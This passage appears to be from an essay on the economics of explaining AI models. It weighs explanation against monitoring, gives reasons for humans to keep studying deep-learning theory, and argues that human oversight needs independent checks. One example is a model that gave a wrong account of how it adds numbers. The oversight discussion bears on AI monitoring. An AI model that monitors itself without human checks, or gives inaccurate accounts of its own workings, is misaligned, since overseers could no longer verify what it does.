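These statements show what companies want the public and their own staff to believe about the work, which may not be why they pay for it. Spending would be better evidence, especially if it showed how much went to explaining models and how much to monitoring them. The distinction matters because a company that wants to catch dangerous behaviour may be satisfied with a detector that works for unknown reasons. Similarly, a lender may need only a few reasons that a court will accept.

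### Leaving the explaining to AI

Simon and his co-authors give three reasons for people to work on explanations, even though AI might soon understand itself better than they could. First, theory is already useful, so work on it will bring benefits in the near term. Second, AI is unlikely to solve the theory of deep learning suddenly and alone, and experts will probably work with it for some time. Third, people will have to oversee AI systems unless they are willing to let the systems monitor themselves, and oversight is easier with a theory that people can understand.

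The first reply is true but modest, because even according to the paper, theory plays little role in daily practice. The second is a forecast that rapid progress in AI could prove wrong. The third is the strongest because it would hold even if AI did all the research. An AI system's explanation of how it works can be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it adds numbers was, so people need an independent way to check it. They would have to understand the explanation well enough to test it, even if they didn't discover it themselves.

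Automated research could reduce the cost of explanations or the demand for them. In the training example, an explanation costing $200,000 was worth buying only if each run cost more than about $4,400. If AI cut the price of the explanation to $20,000, it would be worth buying for runs costing as little as $440. But if AI also made each run ten times cheaper, a $4,400 run would cost $440, and the engineers would have no more reason to buy the explanation than before. If the cost of runs fell faster than the cost of explanations, the engineers would have less reason to buy one.

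The balance between seeking explanations and relying on trial and error probably differs between fields. AI can already do much of the work of explaining a neural network, as the agents that described neurons in Qwen did. It can also run thousands of small experiments on networks, which makes trial and error easier. It does much less to make drug trials easier, because patients still have to take the drug and wait. Medical researchers may therefore gain more reason to look for mechanisms, if knowing them helps researchers choose which drugs to test.

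If AI speeds up producing hypotheses more than testing them, scientists will have to leave more of them untested. A hypothesis can be a proposed mechanism or just a guess that a certain compound will work, and scientists under pressure for results may test the guesses first. In that case, AI would produce more possible explanations without showing which are true.
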